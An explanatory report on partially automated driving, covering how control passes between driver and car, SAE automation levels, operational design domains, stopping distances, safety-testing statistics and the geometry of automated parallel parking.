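# Partially automated driving: how control passes between driver and car, and why limiting the task makes it workable

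## How driving is divided between the driver and the car

In partially automated driving, a person and a computer share the driving on one journey. The car may steer and keep its distance while the person watches the road, or it may do all the driving on one stretch and leave the rest to the person. Systems that need constant watching are already common. In July 2026 China's industry ministry put their penetration rate in passenger vehicles at 70.5 per cent, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Systems that let the person look away work only under particular conditions.

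### One journey, three changes of control

Suppose a woman drives to work in a car with two automated systems, one for motorways and one for parking.

At 8.00 she leaves home and drives through town with neither system running. She steers, brakes for a bus and watches a cyclist to her left.

At 8.12 she takes the slip road and merges into the motorway traffic, still driving. By 8.14 she has settled in a lane, and a dashboard light shows that the motorway system is available. She presses a button to start it, and control passes to the car.

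For the next 24 minutes the car steers, keeps its distance from the lorry ahead and brakes when the lorry brakes, while the driver reads a report. She has to stay awake and in her seat because she may have to drive again earlier than planned.

At 8.38, when she is a couple of kilometres from her exit, a chime sounds and a prompt to drive appears on the dashboard. She puts the report down, looks at the road and the mirrors, and takes the wheel, and control passes from the car to her. She leaves the motorway and drives through ordinary streets to a car park.

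At 8.49 she stops at the entrance, gets out and starts the parking system from her phone. Control passes back to the car, which finds a space and parks while she walks to the office.

In everyday English, the car "took over" at 8.14 and the driver "took over" at 8.38. The driver chose when to make the first change, and she was watching the road and knew what the traffic around her was doing. The software determined the timing of the second, when she was looking at a page. Engineers use "takeover" only for the change from car to driver. A takeover request, like the 8.38 chime, is the system's signal that the driver must resume driving. United Nations vehicle rules call this signal a "transition demand".

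### The driving task and its limits

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, prepared this edition with the international standards body ISO. The standard discourages using the word "control" on its own, because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it, and instead recommends naming the work that someone performs.

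That work is the driving task ("dynamic driving task" in the standard). It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling to other road users with lights, indicators or horn. It includes tiny steering corrections as well as decisions to overtake. Choosing a destination, a route or a time to leave is part of driving but not of the driving task. The woman in the example therefore remained in charge of the destination all morning, even at 8.25 with the report in her lap.

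An automated system performs its share of the driving task only in the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic. Together, these conditions are called its operational design domain, or "domain" for short. One of SAE International's examples is a system for motorway-type roads in slow traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. All of these conditions must hold at once, so the car is outside its domain if there are roadworks, even in slow traffic and fair weather.

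The edge of a domain can be blurred. For example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines may cross a short stretch where they have worn away by using a digital map or following the vehicle in front. If the lines vanish again and stay missing for longer, it issues a takeover request. So not every lapse in conditions counts as leaving the domain, and at the levels where the person may look away, software has to determine which ones do.

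### Levels 2, 3 and 4

J3016 classifies systems by how much of the driving task they perform and by who responds when a system can no longer perform it. At Level 0, the driver does everything. Level 1 systems handle steering or speed but not both. At Level 5, the car can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could. Most of the systems covered in this report are at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls speed. It can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a warning. According to SAE's consumer chart, which appears in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), you remain the driver "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". By the quicker test in *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website NewlyPossible.org, anyone who is supposed to be paying attention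 is still driving.

At Level 3 the car does the whole driving task within its domain. The person may look away but must take over when asked, which makes her the fallback user. SAE International's standard, J3016, calls her a "fallback-ready user" and defines her as someone qualified and able to drive who is receptive to takeover requests and to obvious faults in the vehicle. Being receptive takes less attention than watching. She should notice a chime, or the lurch of a burst tyre, as people notice a telephone ringing without having listened for it. She is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, since that does not affect how the car drives itself. J3016 even allows the fallback user to be somewhere else and drive by remote link. The regulations of the California Department of Motor Vehicles are narrower and require her to be in the driver's seat.

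At Level 4 the car also does the whole driving task within its domain, and it can reach a safe stop without a person's help. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger while the system runs, and can sleep. If that person does not start driving when the motorway ends, the car stops safely by itself.

Levels 3 and 4 look identical from inside the car when nothing goes wrong, because in both the system drives while the person reads. SAE International separates them by treating the driving task and the fallback as distinct functions. The fallback is the response to a serious fault or to the end of the domain, and it means either continuing to drive or bringing the vehicle to a stable stop. A system can drive well in a traffic jam and still have no reliable way of dealing with a crash scene across its lanes. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder,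 but they are not Level 4 because they can't do so every time the situation requires it.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed? | The car | The car | The car |
| Who watches the road? | The driver | The car | The car |
| Who acts when something fails? | The driver, at once | The fallback user, after a takeover request or on noticing an obvious fault | The car |
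| Who must notice that the limits have been reached? | The driver | The car | The car |

The difference in the last row usually gets too little attention. Level 3 and Level 4 systems, by definition, check that they are inside their domain, refuse to start outside it and respond when they are about to leave it. The definition of Level 2 includes no such check, so the driver has to decide whether the road and the weather suit the system and notice when they no longer do.

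Failures follow the same pattern. When a radar sensor fails in one of J3016's Level 3 examples, the system issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds while it slows the car. When a camera fails in the standard's example of a Level 1 steering aid, the aid displays a message and switches off immediately. This abrupt shutoff is tolerable only because the driver is already watching the road.

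Drivers can also take back the driving task without a request from the car. At Levels 2 and 3, the system must disengage immediately. A Level 4 system may delay disengaging, for instance in the middle of a tight bend, until the driver is steering properly.

The levels classify particular functions of a car rather than rank them, and one car may offer several. SAE International describes a vehicle with Level 2 assistance for highways, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, each engaged at a different time. A higher level also doesn't mean that a system works on more roads. According to TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*, BMW plans to launch a Level 2 system in Germany in early 2027 that will assist the driver on motorways, country roads and city streets, including roundabouts. The driver has to pay attention throughout. A Level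 4 parking system might work in only one car park, but its user can go shopping while the car parks itself.

The new edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dated 20 September 2026, changes the official wording to make these differences plainer. It keeps the six levels but replaces short names such as "conditional driving automation" with descriptions of what the person has to do, and it includes a caution that these descriptions are not the definitions. In the Level 4 description, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk", although a person may still have to drive to complete the trip.

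A more serious difficulty is that a system's level describes what its manufacturer intends it to do. SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level, and it leaves the assignment to the manufacturer. The human roles also describe what is intended, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still, by definition, the fallback user. The table above therefore shows who is supposed to do each job. Getting people to do those jobs is the hardest part of the design, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment rather than inferred from the definitions.

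### Three jobs for the person

J3016 calls systems that cover only part of a journey "sub-trip features". They need a human driver for at least some of every trip, but "needs a human driver" can refer to three jobs that make very different demands.

One of the driver's tasks is to bring the car to the starting point, the place and state in which the system can begin. The woman did this twice, once by merging into the motorway traffic and once by stopping at the car park entrance. This is ordinary driving by someone who is already alert, and she can take as long as she likes.

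The driver also supervises the car while it steers, watching the road and the system and staying ready to correct the car at any moment. This may go on for hours while almost nothing happens.

The remaining job is to take back control on request. The person may have been doing something else entirely, and has a short time to understand the situation and start driving.

All sub-trip systems need someone to bring the car to the starting point, but not all of them need someone to do the other two jobs. Three of the illustrations in J3016 show this with hypothetical designs of familiar kinds.

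With a Level 3 traffic-jam system, the person drives to the motorway and into the congestion, starts the system and can then stop supervising it. She must resume control on request, for example when the traffic clears and the car is about to leave the conditions the system is designed for.

A driver using a Level 2 remote parking system has to supervise it but does not have to respond to takeover requests. She stops near a space, gets out, and holds down a button on the key while the car moves in. If a dog runs into the car's path, she has to notice it herself and let go of the button to stop the car, because no signal prompts her to.

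A Level 4 valet parking system doesn't need the driver to supervise it or be ready to take over. The driver leaves the car at the edge of the car park and walks away. When she summons it later, the car completes the automated drive and stops before she gets in and drives home.

A Level 4 motorway system is close to the valet case, except that its user will normally want to drive again when the motorway ends, so the car will alert her shortly beforehand. The alert might sound exactly like the chime at 8.38, but SAE International does not count it as a takeover request, because the car can keep her safe even if she ignores it.

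Separating the jobs also makes a manufacturer's trade-offs easier to see. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker with approval to use a Level 3 system in the United States. The system, Drive Pilot, let drivers stop watching the road, but only on certain roads and at speeds of around 40 mph, so it was useful mainly in slow traffic. According to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*, which relays a report by the car magazine Motor1, the company is now concentrating in the United States on Level 2 assistance for whole trips, in town and on highways, and expects Level 4 in its production cars only after 2030. With Level 2, its customers will get help on far more of the journey but will have to watch the road the whole time.

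Any system that shares the driving with a person involves some version of that trade. How does limiting the car's task help, and what burden does the driver's task impose?

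## Setting the limits: why a bounded driving task is easier to automate

A manufacturer that wants to limit the car's task has to write the limits down precisely. "Motorways in good weather" is too vague for an engineer to test or for software to check, because it leaves open how much rain makes the weather bad and whether a slip road counts as part of the motorway.

### Writing the domain down

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives manufacturers a common list of conditions to choose from, divided into three branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as road types, lane markings, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, fog and dust, light, and wireless connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. Each branch divides into attributes and sub-attributes, and whoever writes the domain must supply an objective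 measurement for every attribute.

PAS 1883, the British specification that informed the ISO standard, shows the units most clearly. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, gives rainfall in millimetres per hour. Rain under 2.5 is light, 2.5 to 7.6 is moderate and 7.6 to 50 is heavy. Wind speed is averaged over some minutes, and gusts are given separately. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night means less than 1 lux. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has since rewritten the specification as guidance for applying the ISO standard.

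Limits need figures because words like "heavy" cover a wide range. Khastgir includes the domain for an off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, where the vehicle could share its space with pedestrians and animals, in wind of up to 15 metres per second and rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour. That rate counts as heavy rain on the specification's own scale, but a limit of "heavy rain" would also have allowed rain five times as intense.

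Under ISO's rules, omissions make a domain larger. A manufacturer that lists rainfall without a figure has accepted every kind of rain, including cloudbursts. One that names a zone has accepted everything inside it unless it writes an exclusion.

Some limits depend on others. ISO gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in the rain. A yes-or-no checklist can't express such a rule, so Khastgir also shows how to write a domain in sentences, with exceptions. A limit can also include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain, so that a short burst would not trigger a takeover request.

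For the two systems in the commuter's car, a much shortened domain might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Attribute | Motorway system | Parking system |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway main carriageway, no slip roads | One named car park |
| Speed | Up to 95 km/h, or 60 km/h in rain | Up to 5 km/h |
| Rain | Under 2.5 mm/h, averaged over a minute | Up to 7.6 mm/h |
| Light | Above 2,000 lux | Any, if the car park's lamps are on |
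| Road users | Motor vehicles | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals |
| Roadworks | None | None |

The manufacturer can check the road type on a map before selling any cars, but only the car can check for rain, and it has to do so continuously. The row for road users differs from the others because specifying "motor vehicles" doesn't keep other road users away.

The designer still has to choose a value for each limit. According to Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, the limits may come from what the car can perceive or from how well it can move. For example, low, bright sun can blind a camera, and ice can lengthen the stopping distance. Cho (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that the designer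 treat every relevant condition as a dimension, estimate the risk that the system will fail at each combination, and draw the boundary around the combinations where that risk is acceptable. On this view, a manufacturer that can't show acceptable risk inside its boundary should narrow the boundary.

### What a limit makes easier

*Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, makes the usual argument for limits. More unexpected situations can arise in a more open environment, so narrower conditions make it easier to ensure that the system can handle everything relevant. The paper gives driverless underground trains as an example of high automation in a very restricted setting.

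A bounded driving task seems easier to automate, but there are several possible reasons for this, any of which can hold without the others. A limit might reduce the variety of road users and manoeuvres. It might give the system a known starting state, a clear definition of success or a safe way to stop. It might also leave a set of situations small enough to test. Parking and motorway driving are both common candidates for automation, but they have different advantages from this list.

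Motorways remove much of the variety in road users and manoeuvres. ISO defines them as high-traffic roads that ban pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles. Everyone on a carriageway is supposed to be going the same way, and nobody turns across the traffic. *Fatality Facts 2024*, from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, gives an idea of what the car avoids by staying off city streets: pedestrian deaths, cyclist deaths and deaths at intersections are all more prevalent in urban areas.

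A car park does badly on the same test. Shoppers push trolleys between the cars, children run out from behind them, and other drivers reverse without looking. The car needs only a few manoeuvres, but it may meet nearly every kind of road user it would meet in a street. If parking is easier to automate, it must be for another reason.

**A known starting state.** The driver does some of the difficult work before the system starts. The commuter had merged and settled in a lane by 8.14, so the motorway system never had to. It could also check its sensors and the conditions before taking control. The parking system has an even easier start because the car is stationary, which gives it several seconds to work out the car's position. If it fails, the driver parks the car herself.

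This knowledge becomes less useful as the car moves. A parking manoeuvre might cover 100 metres in two minutes, and much of what the car sensed at the beginning will still be there at the end. In 24 minutes at 90 km/h, the commuter's car covers 36 kilometres. By then it may be raining, the lane lines may be worn, and the lorry in front may be gone. Knowing the starting conditions therefore helps a motorway system for the first few seconds, after which the system depends on checking conditions continuously.

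Parking has a clear definition of success. The car must be stationary within the lines, with no damage to it or anything around it. An engineer can measure all of this with a tape and a camera, and the system can measure most of it too.

Motorway driving has no moment when an engineer can see that the task has succeeded, as there is when a car is parked in a bay. The system succeeds only if nothing bad happens for as long as it is on, which is much harder to observe. An engineer can record how far the car strays from the middle of its lane or how large a gap it leaves, but the car can score well on both for an hour and then hit a stationary vehicle.

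### When stopping is a solution

The largest difference between driving in a car park and driving on a fast road is what happens when the software can't determine what to do. Stopping the car works well in a car park but badly on a fast road.

A moving car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, ½*mv*². If it brakes at a constant rate *a*, it travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. The table below assumes a 2,000 kg car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is a firm stop on a good surface. It leaves out any delay before the brakes act.

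| Speed | Kinetic energy | Braking distance | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 1.9 kJ | 0.16 m | 0.2 s |
| 60 km/h | 278 kJ | 23 m | 2.8 s |
| 95 km/h | 696 kJ | 58 m | 4.4 s |
| 130 km/h | 1,304 kJ | 109 m | 6.0 s |

Kinetic energy and stopping distance both rise with the square of speed, so a car at 130 km/h, 26 times as fast as the parking car, has 676 times the energy and needs 676 times the distance to stop. A heavier car has more energy at the same speed but stops in the same distance, provided that its brakes and tyres can deliver the assumed deceleration.

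At 5 km/h, a car needs less than about 30 centimetres to stop once it starts braking. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels another 70 centimetres, so at parking speed quicker detection shortens the stopping distance more than better brakes would. A two-tonne car at walking pace can still crush someone against a wall, but the system can stop whenever it is unsure. If it stops for a shadow or a plastic bag, it can check again and carry on, and the worst result is usually a delay for the driver behind.

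Stopping solves most problems in a car park because the stationary car is already in a fairly safe place. At 130 km/h, stopping as readily is dangerous. The stop takes six seconds and 109 metres, and half a second's delay adds another 18 metres. The car then stands in a lane where other vehicles are arriving at 130 km/h, each needing 109 metres to stop. To reach a safer place, such as a hard shoulder, it has to keep driving and perhaps change lanes, possibly with the same fault that prompted the stop.

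A normal following distance can be too short when a stationary obstacle suddenly appears. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes the half-speedometer rule taught to German learners, which sets the following distance in metres at half the speed in km/h. At 130 km/h that gives 65 metres, although the car needs 109 to stop. The rule works because the vehicle in front also needs distance to stop. But if the lorry ahead swerves and reveals a broken-down car 65 metres away, the automated car will hit the broken-down car at about 82 km/h even with instant braking, unless it can steer clear. At 60 km/h the rule gives 30 metres and the car needs 23 to stop, which leaves it about 0.4 seconds to react.

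This is a strong reason to begin with slow motorway traffic. In a traffic jam, the car can stop within the gap ahead and the vehicles behind are also slow, so the conditions are closer to those in a car park than anywhere else on the motorway.

Weather can change a car's braking distance during a drive. If a slippery surface halves the available braking to 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance from 130 km/h doubles to about 217 metres. Fraunhofer gives the example of a car following another at a distance that is safe in the dry but becomes too short when rain begins. The system can drop back, but until it has done so, the car is at risk if the one in front brakes hard. Fraunhofer's researchers therefore set thresholds for the car's remaining braking capacity and for the time it needs to become safe again. If the car can't meet them, it should begin a minimal risk manoeuvre instead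 of driving on.

### A set of situations small enough to test

A written domain gives testers a starting point. In the sequence ISO describes, engineers first analyse the domain to produce scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. They add the behaviour of other road users, including bad behaviour, and then specify speeds, distances and weather until each scenario is detailed enough to run. They use the domain again to sort the scenarios into those inside it, outside it and on its boundary. Scenarios outside the domain test whether the system refuses to start.

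The number of cases grows quickly as more conditions vary. A cut-in can vary in five ways: the automated car's speed, the other car's speed, the gap, the time the other driver takes to move across, and the rain. With ten values for each, there are 100,000 cases. Adding the curve of the road, the light and the weight of the luggage, also with ten values each, brings the total to 100 million. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, call this problem "dimensionality explosion". It is an obvious objection to the idea that a limited domain leaves few enough situations to test.

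The same multiplication also makes limits effective. If a manufacturer halves the range of all eight quantities and keeps the spacing between the values, one case in 256 remains. Removing a quantity, for instance by ruling out night driving, reduces the number further. There may still be far too many cases to run one by one, so testers need to be able to find the dangerous ones among them.

Wu and colleagues do this by using the results of earlier simulations to choose which ones to run next. Their program divides the range of possibilities into regions and takes more samples where hazardous results seem likely, especially along the border between safe and hazardous cases. A neural network trained on the results predicts the outcomes of cases the program hasn't run. Finally, the program groups the failures into box-shaped regions whose size the testers can calculate. In their experiments,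 it identified hazardous regions well whether few or many quantities varied.

A designer can respond to such a region by improving the software or by changing the domain. Suppose the car fails when another vehicle cuts in closely at over 80 km/h in the rain. The manufacturer can't stop other people from cutting in, but it can lower the car's permitted speed in the rain to 70 km/h, which puts the whole region outside the domain. Someone building a car that must drive anywhere doesn't have this option. That seems to me the best practical argument for limits, better than the more familiar one about simplicity.

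Parking can be limited even more tightly. If a Level 4 system only has to work in one car park with 400 bays, its makers can try every bay from both directions in 800 runs, then repeat the runs at night and in the rain. No one can try every kilometre of a motorway network in every state of traffic. Even in the car park, though, the makers still have to imagine what people will do.

Searches like this cover only the quantities that somebody thought to vary. If nobody included a ladder falling off a van, the search won't show how the car handles that, even if it tests a billion cut-ins.

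### Why proof from mileage gets harder

Testing on real roads has the great advantage of exposing the car to unexpected hazards, such as a ladder lying in the lane, but the car would have to drive too far to prove it is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated the distance and concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety as measured by deaths.

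Their simplest calculation assumes a perfect test with no deaths at all. Let *p* be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is still high, a car as dangerous as *p* could easily have completed the test by luck. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the tester needs *n* to be large enough to bring the probability down to 5 per cent. For very small values of *p*, this gives

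*n* = −ln(0.05)/*p*, or roughly 3/*p*.

In 2013 the American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so *n* is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. By the same reasoning, a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just show that it is below a set limit, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

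Limiting a system to motorways lengthens the test, because human drivers are also safer there. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles across all roads in 2024 and 0.57 on interstates, the main American motorway network. With 0.57 in the formula, the requirement is about 526 million failure-free miles, roughly twice the distance required at the all-roads rate.

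Kalra and Paddock used the rate for all roads because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere, and they noted that other kinds of automation would need other benchmarks. Leaving out motorcycle deaths, for example, would lower the human death rate and raise the test mileage required.

The required test mileage doubles only because the car is being compared with human drivers on motorways, who have fewer fatal crashes per mile. A regulator content with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on motorways could still accept 275 million test miles, but might then approve a car nearly twice as deadly as the drivers it replaces there. Higher speeds shorten the testing. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 60 mph would cover 526 million miles in ten years, while the same fleet restricted to traffic jams at 25 mph would take 24 years.

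Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. In 2013 there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which reduces the failure-free distance to about 3.9 million miles. A manufacturer could drive that far, although a good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths.

The safety of a parking system is better measured per manoeuvre than per mile. If a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that a system injured someone less than once in a million manoeuvres, it would need about three million manoeuvres without an injury. Ten thousand customers using the system once a day would complete that many in about ten months, though it would be a lot for one company's test drivers.

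Limiting the driving task makes a system easier to analyse and to test by scenario, but it can also make safety harder to prove from mileage. This is one reason approval tends to rest on a safety case, a structured argument backed by several kinds of evidence, rather than on distance driven.

### What still gets in

The most obvious objection is that the real world may not match the description of the domain. Mattresses fall off roof racks, drivers get out of broken-down cars and walk along the carriageway, and occasionally someone joins a motorway in the wrong direction. ISO concedes this. It distinguishes the domain a system is designed for from the "target operational domain", the real place where people will use it, and says that in practice no definition of the design domain will cover everything in the target domain.

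A car designed to drive itself only on motorways must still avoid a man on the carriageway, even though pedestrians are outside its domain. But it has to infer less about him than it would in town. On a city street, it has to work out whether a person on the kerb is about to cross, has seen the car or is just waiting for a bus, and it must do so hundreds of times an hour without stopping for everyone. On a motorway, it can treat any person on foot as an emergency, slowing down and moving away without working out what he intends.

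I find this reply about half convincing. It reduces the judgement required, but a dark figure at 109 metres is still just as hard to detect, and because such events are rare, engineers will have few real examples to learn from. Designers should therefore include foreseeable intruders in their tests and set a maximum speed low enough for the car to stop within the range of its sensors, since a lower speed limit helps more here than a stricter list of permitted road users.

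A related objection is that fatal crashes still happen inside the domain. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2025), from the American road-safety regulator, estimates 1,846 deaths on rural interstates and 3,122 on urban ones in 2024. Staying on motorways is still worthwhile, because it roughly halves the death rate per mile. Some of the motorway deaths would fall outside a narrower domain that also excluded darkness or high speed, but the figures by road type don't show how many.

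According to Hawkins, a manufacturer must show that the car drives safely within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by itself or by handing over to a driver. The hardest objection to limiting the task is that, if detecting this change means recognising anything that could go wrong, the car still faces the open-ended problem the limits were meant to remove.

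Even a simple limit, such as the table's 2.5 mm/h of rain, can be hard to detect. Khastgir points out that rainfall varies over seconds and over tens of metres, and that the rate at the car's position may be far higher than the average. A weather station's reading therefore can't show whether the car is inside its domain at that moment. ISO requires domains that the system can compare with its surroundings and expects the system to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act, but the standard leaves the requirements for monitoring to others.

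Many edges of the domain are known in advance, such as the end of the motorway or the wall of the car park, and a map can supply them. For others, the car can measure the effect instead of identifying the cause. If it can normally detect a vehicle at 150 metres and now manages only 80, it should slow down or call the driver back, whether the reason is fog, spray or a dirty lens. Neither method catches conditions that the sensors wrongly report as normal, such as a lane closed by a police officer's hand signals that the software doesn't recognise. Hawkins acknowledges that no taxonomy guarantees that a designer has thought of them all, and adding ever more detail eventually makes the domain too large to work with. He recommends starting with a coarse description and refining it where experience shows that the car is sensitive.

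Handling the edge is therefore a smaller problem than driving anywhere, but it is still open-ended. It is also much easier at 5 km/h, because the car can stop first and resolve any uncertainty afterwards. The later account of takeover requests covers how a car detects the edge and what it does next.

### Does learned driving make limits unnecessary?

The case for limits developed when driving software was built from separate parts that identified objects, predicted their movements and planned a path. Engineers had to anticipate many situations explicitly, so every new kind of junction meant more work. A model trained end to end learns from recordings of driving to turn sensor data more or less directly into a path or into steering and speed. In 2025 and 2026, such models can handle city streets while a driver supervises. If one model can learn to drive on motorways, at roundabouts and in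 car parks from the same sort of data, it may not need to be restricted to any of them.

I think this weakens the premise that limiting the kinds of road user and manoeuvre greatly reduces the engineering needed. That used to be true, but the saving may be smaller with a learned model. Broad training may even make a limited system safer, because a model trained on thousands of pedestrians in town has a better chance of recognising a man on the motorway than one trained only on motorways. But a manufacturer can train a model broadly and still restrict where customers may use the system.

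Using a learned model changes little about the other premises. The car still needs 109 metres to stop from 130 km/h, and the calculation of failure-free miles is the same whatever software is driving.

Supervised driving is also weaker evidence than it appears of how safely a car would drive unsupervised. Suppose a car needs one safety-critical correction from its driver every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives that far in a year would correct it about once a year and might reasonably feel that the car drove itself. If nobody were supervising and one in a hundred of the missed corrections led to an injury, there would be 100 injuries per 100 million miles, compared with the 77 reported for human drivers in 2013. A system can therefore seem almost flawless to every owner and still be worse than an average driver when nobody is supervising it.

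Learned models also give domains a new use. Fraunhofer notes that machine learning depends on its training data, so developers need to know whether those data represent the conditions in which the system will run. To check this, they need a written domain to compare the data with. A network will generally produce a path for any images it receives, even images unlike anything in its training, so something other than the network has to establish whether the path can be trusted.

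Fraunhofer's survey of the field finds high automation in tightly restricted settings. In very open settings, it generally finds only lower levels of automation, which a person must monitor. Driverless taxis do not fit this pattern neatly, because they carry passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. Their operators still choose the service area and can suspend the service in bad weather, so the taxis' operating domain is broad but still limited.

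They suggest that the variety of road users is not an absolute barrier, and that a company with enough data, sensors and money can widen a domain considerably. To show that a privately owned car needs no domain, a manufacturer would need evidence of low failure rates across ordinary roads and weather, collected without a driver correcting the car's mistakes.

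## Parking: the driver finds the space and the car finishes the manoeuvre

Most parking systems cannot search for a space. The driver has to pass one and stop close enough to it before the software can take over, so parking is the clearest example of a system that needs a person to bring it to a starting point.

Suppose the commuter's usual car park is full and she has to park in the street. Her car also has an ordinary parallel-parking system, which can park it at the kerb once she has found a space.

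### Measuring the space

The driver moves slowly along a row of parked cars. Sensors near the corners of the car send out ultrasonic pulses and time the echoes. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo from a car door 1.5 metres away returns in just under nine milliseconds. The measured distance jumps when the car reaches a gap and drops again at the next parked car. Wheel sensors record how far the car rolls between those two changes, which gives the length of the space.

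The car measures the gap more accurately if the driver passes it slowly. At 10 km/h, the car moves about 14 centimetres between readings from a sensor that takes 20 a second, so the sensor could misplace each end of the gap by that much. Cameras can detect the painted lines of a bay with no cars on either side, which sensors that rely on echoes can't.

The software then accepts or rejects the space. *Active Park Assist Draft Test Procedure Validation* (Fogle, Arquette and Forkenbrock, 2021) describes tests of this step on three cars for the American regulator NHTSA. In the basic trials of reversing into a bay at right angles to the lane, a 2017 Tesla Model S and a 2018 Cadillac CT6 each failed to detect the space in two of five attempts. The Tesla would not park parallel to the road without a kerb, so the test needed one about 12 centimetres high. Rejecting a good space does little harm,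 because the driver can park the car herself, but accepting a bad one can waste more time, as when the Cadillac made several attempts at a bay and then gave up.

When the third car, a 2017 BMW 540i, found a space, it told the driver to stop. She then had to switch on the indicator, read a reminder that she was still responsible for paying attention, take her hands off the wheel and press a button. The car took control only when she released the brake.

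### How long the space has to be

In *The Geometry of Perfect Parking*, which the carmaker Vauxhall commissioned, the mathematician Simon Blackburn (2009) worked out the shortest space that a car can enter in one reverse movement. In his calculation, the car reverses at full lock until it is parallel to the kerb, then drives straight forward into the middle of the space.

With the steering at full lock, every part of the car moves in a circle around one fixed point. In the last part of the manoeuvre, that point is on the road side of the car, level with the rear wheels. The front corner nearest the kerb swings through a wide circle and must clear the car parked in front.

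The calculation uses four lengths. In this example, the turning radius *r*, measured to the outer front wheel, is 5.5 metres, and the wheelbase *l*, the distance between the front and rear axles, is 2.6 metres. The distance *k* from the front axle to the nose is 0.8 metres, and the width *w* of the parked car ahead is 1.8 metres.

The turning point, the rear wheel by the kerb and the front wheel by the kerb form a right-angled triangle. Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance from the turning point to the rear wheel:

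√(*r*² − *l*²) = 4.85 m.

The corner of the nose is *l* + *k*, or 3.4 metres, ahead of the rear axle. A second right-angled triangle gives its distance from the turning point:

√((*r*² − *l*²) + (*l* + *k*)²) = 5.92 m.

At the tightest fit, the nearest corner of the parked car lies on the same circle, also 5.92 metres from the turning point. It sticks out *w* from the kerb, so its sideways distance from the turning point is 4.85 − 1.8 = 3.05 metres. A third triangle puts it √(5.92² − 3.05²) = 5.08 metres ahead of the rear axle. The nose ends up only 3.4 metres ahead of that axle, so 1.68 metres of empty road remain in front of it. Written as one formula, the extra length is

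√((*r*² − *l*²) + (*l* + *k*)² − (√(*r*² − *l*²) − *w*)²) − *l* − *k*.

If the commuter's car is 4.3 metres long, it needs a space of 5.98 metres, which is 1.68 metres more than its length. The car in Blackburn's example, with a slightly smaller turning circle, a longer nose and a narrower parked car beside the space, needs 1.43 metres more than its length. A car that turns less tightly needs more room, and raising *r* from 5.5 to 6 metres adds about 19 centimetres.

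These figures include no safety margin. Blackburn assumes a flat, wide road and a kerb low enough for the bodywork to swing over it. He also lets the car pass its neighbour with no gap. A real system has to add clearance and an allowance for measurement errors.

Yet some real systems accept shorter spaces. The Volkswagen Golf in Auto Express' *Automatic parking* needed only 1.1 metres more than its own length. A car can save room in two ways. In GeoGebra's *Parallel Parking optimization (US customary units)*, an interactive model that builds on Blackburn's, the car can finish reversing a little way from the kerb and straighten up as it pulls forward. A car can also shuffle backwards and forwards, and Blackburn points out that in his model a driver who does this enough times can get into any space longer than the car.

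The number of movements needed rises quickly as the space shrinks. Each movement shifts the car sideways by roughly *c*²/(4*ρ*), where *c* is the spare length and *ρ* is the tightest radius that the midpoint between the rear wheels can follow. If those wheels are 1.5 metres apart, *ρ* is about 4.1 metres in this example. With a metre to spare, each movement brings the car about 6 centimetres nearer the kerb, so closing a 30-centimetre gap takes five movements. With half a metre to spare, it takes 20.

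### Where the driver has to stop

A space can be long enough and still be out of reach from where the driver has stopped. The simplest path into it consists of two circular arcs. The car reverses towards the kerb on one lock and then straightens up on the other. If the two arcs are equal, moving the car sideways by *h* while it travels back along the road by *L* requires a radius of

*ρ* = (*L*² + *h*²)/(4*h*).

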